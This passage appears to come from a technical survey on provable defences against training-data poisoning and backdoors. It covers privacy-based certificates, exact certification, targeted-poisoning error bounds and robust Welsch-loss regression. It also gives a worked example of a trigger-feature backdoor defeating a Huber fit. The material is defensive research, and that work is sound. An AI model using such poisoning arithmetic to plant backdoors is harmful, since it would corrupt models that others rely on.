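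At α = 8, covering even one record requires the prediction to be the same in at least 99.98% of runs. De and colleagues achieved 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about this level in 2022, without extra training data, so this simple calculation may certify almost nothing at a level that allows useful accuracy. Establishing the 1% figure with 95% confidence also takes 299 training runs, all of which must agree.

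*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* obtains tighter certificates by tracking the whole trade-off between α and a small probability that the guarantee fails. It combines private training or partitioning with noise added to the test input, so it covers changes to both the training data and the input. This matters for backdoors because partitioning alone guarantees only that a triggered input gets the same prediction as it would from cleanly trained models, and the trigger might mislead those models too. The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, far below the scale of a language model.

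Other certificates are derived from the training calculation itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers an attacker who can change a small number of examples by any amount and knows the data, the model's starting weights and every setting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) sets up an optimisation problem whose exact solution shows whether a successful attack exists. This method applies to unmodified training, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy, but mixed-integer problems can become very slow to solve as they grow.

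### The best guarantee for one prediction

An attacker who knows which prediction to spoil can defeat a deterministic learner by altering only a tiny fraction of its data. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the next toss by majority. Its error is 50%, the lowest possible. An attacker who knows the next toss and may alter 1% of the data can change the number of heads by 100, or two standard deviations. This almost always produces the wrong majority, raising the error to 98%.

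Randomising the prediction removes this weakness. Suppose the probability of predicting heads rises linearly from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. Altering 1% of the tosses then changes that probability by only 5 percentage points, so the attacker raises the error from 50% to 55%. The randomised rule is somewhat less accurate on clean data. If the coin's true probability of heads is 55%, the rule errs 47.5% of the time instead of 45%.

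Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that if an attacker may corrupt a fraction η of the data, the smallest possible excess error is of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. Excess error is measured relative to the best available model, which need not be perfect. For cases where a perfect model is available, earlier work had shown that the error is of order dη and that randomisation is unnecessary.

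Their learner chooses a model at random and favours those with a small training error, as in the private estimators of the previous section. The same guarantee is possible even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance. But if we ignore constants, the guarantee allows an excess error of 10 percentage points for d = 1 and η = 1%, and at d = 100 it rules out nothing. The theorem therefore shows what is possible for simple models, but it does not certify large neural networks, which have far higher VC dimensions.

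### Regression with corrupted responses

Robust losses have their strongest guarantee when the attacker can change only the responses and wants general failure. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, studied the Welsch loss,

(1 − e^(−τr²/2))/τ,

whose ψ-function, r e^(−τr²/2), is the one that the density power divergence gives for normal errors of known scale. Their adversary sees all the data, knows the true coefficients and alters o of the n responses.

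With p coefficients and n responses, o of them corrupted, the estimation error is of order √(p/n) + o/n, apart from logarithmic factors, if the noise has light tails, and of order √(p/n) + √(o/n) if we know only that the noise has finite variance. No estimator can improve on these orders. For n = 10,000, p = 100 and o = 100, the first term is 0.1 in both cases, and the second is 0.01 for light tails and 0.1 for heavy ones. Corrupted responses that are far enough from the rest have no effect on this estimate, but they still bias a Huber estimate.

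The drop in efficiency can be small. If τ shrinks as the sample grows, the estimator eventually becomes as precise as least squares is on clean data. With τ fixed at 0.25, it loses about 6% of its efficiency when errors are normal. Hammouda and colleagues prove that the loss function, though not convex overall, is strictly convex near the true coefficients, so a good starting value such as a Huber estimate leads to the right minimum.

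The theorem assumes that the inputs have the same variance in every direction. A trigger feature that is zero in all clean rows has zero variance, and rescaling cannot change that, so the guarantee does not cover the backdoor in the illustration.

If some clean rows contain the trigger, they counteract the poison, and the result depends on whether clean or poisoned rows are the majority among rows with the trigger. With 250 poisoned rows and B = 10, the unpenalised Huber fit gives β = 1.1 if 300 clean rows contain the trigger and we ignore noise. If only 200 clean rows contain it, β is 8.9, even with millions of other rows that lack the trigger.
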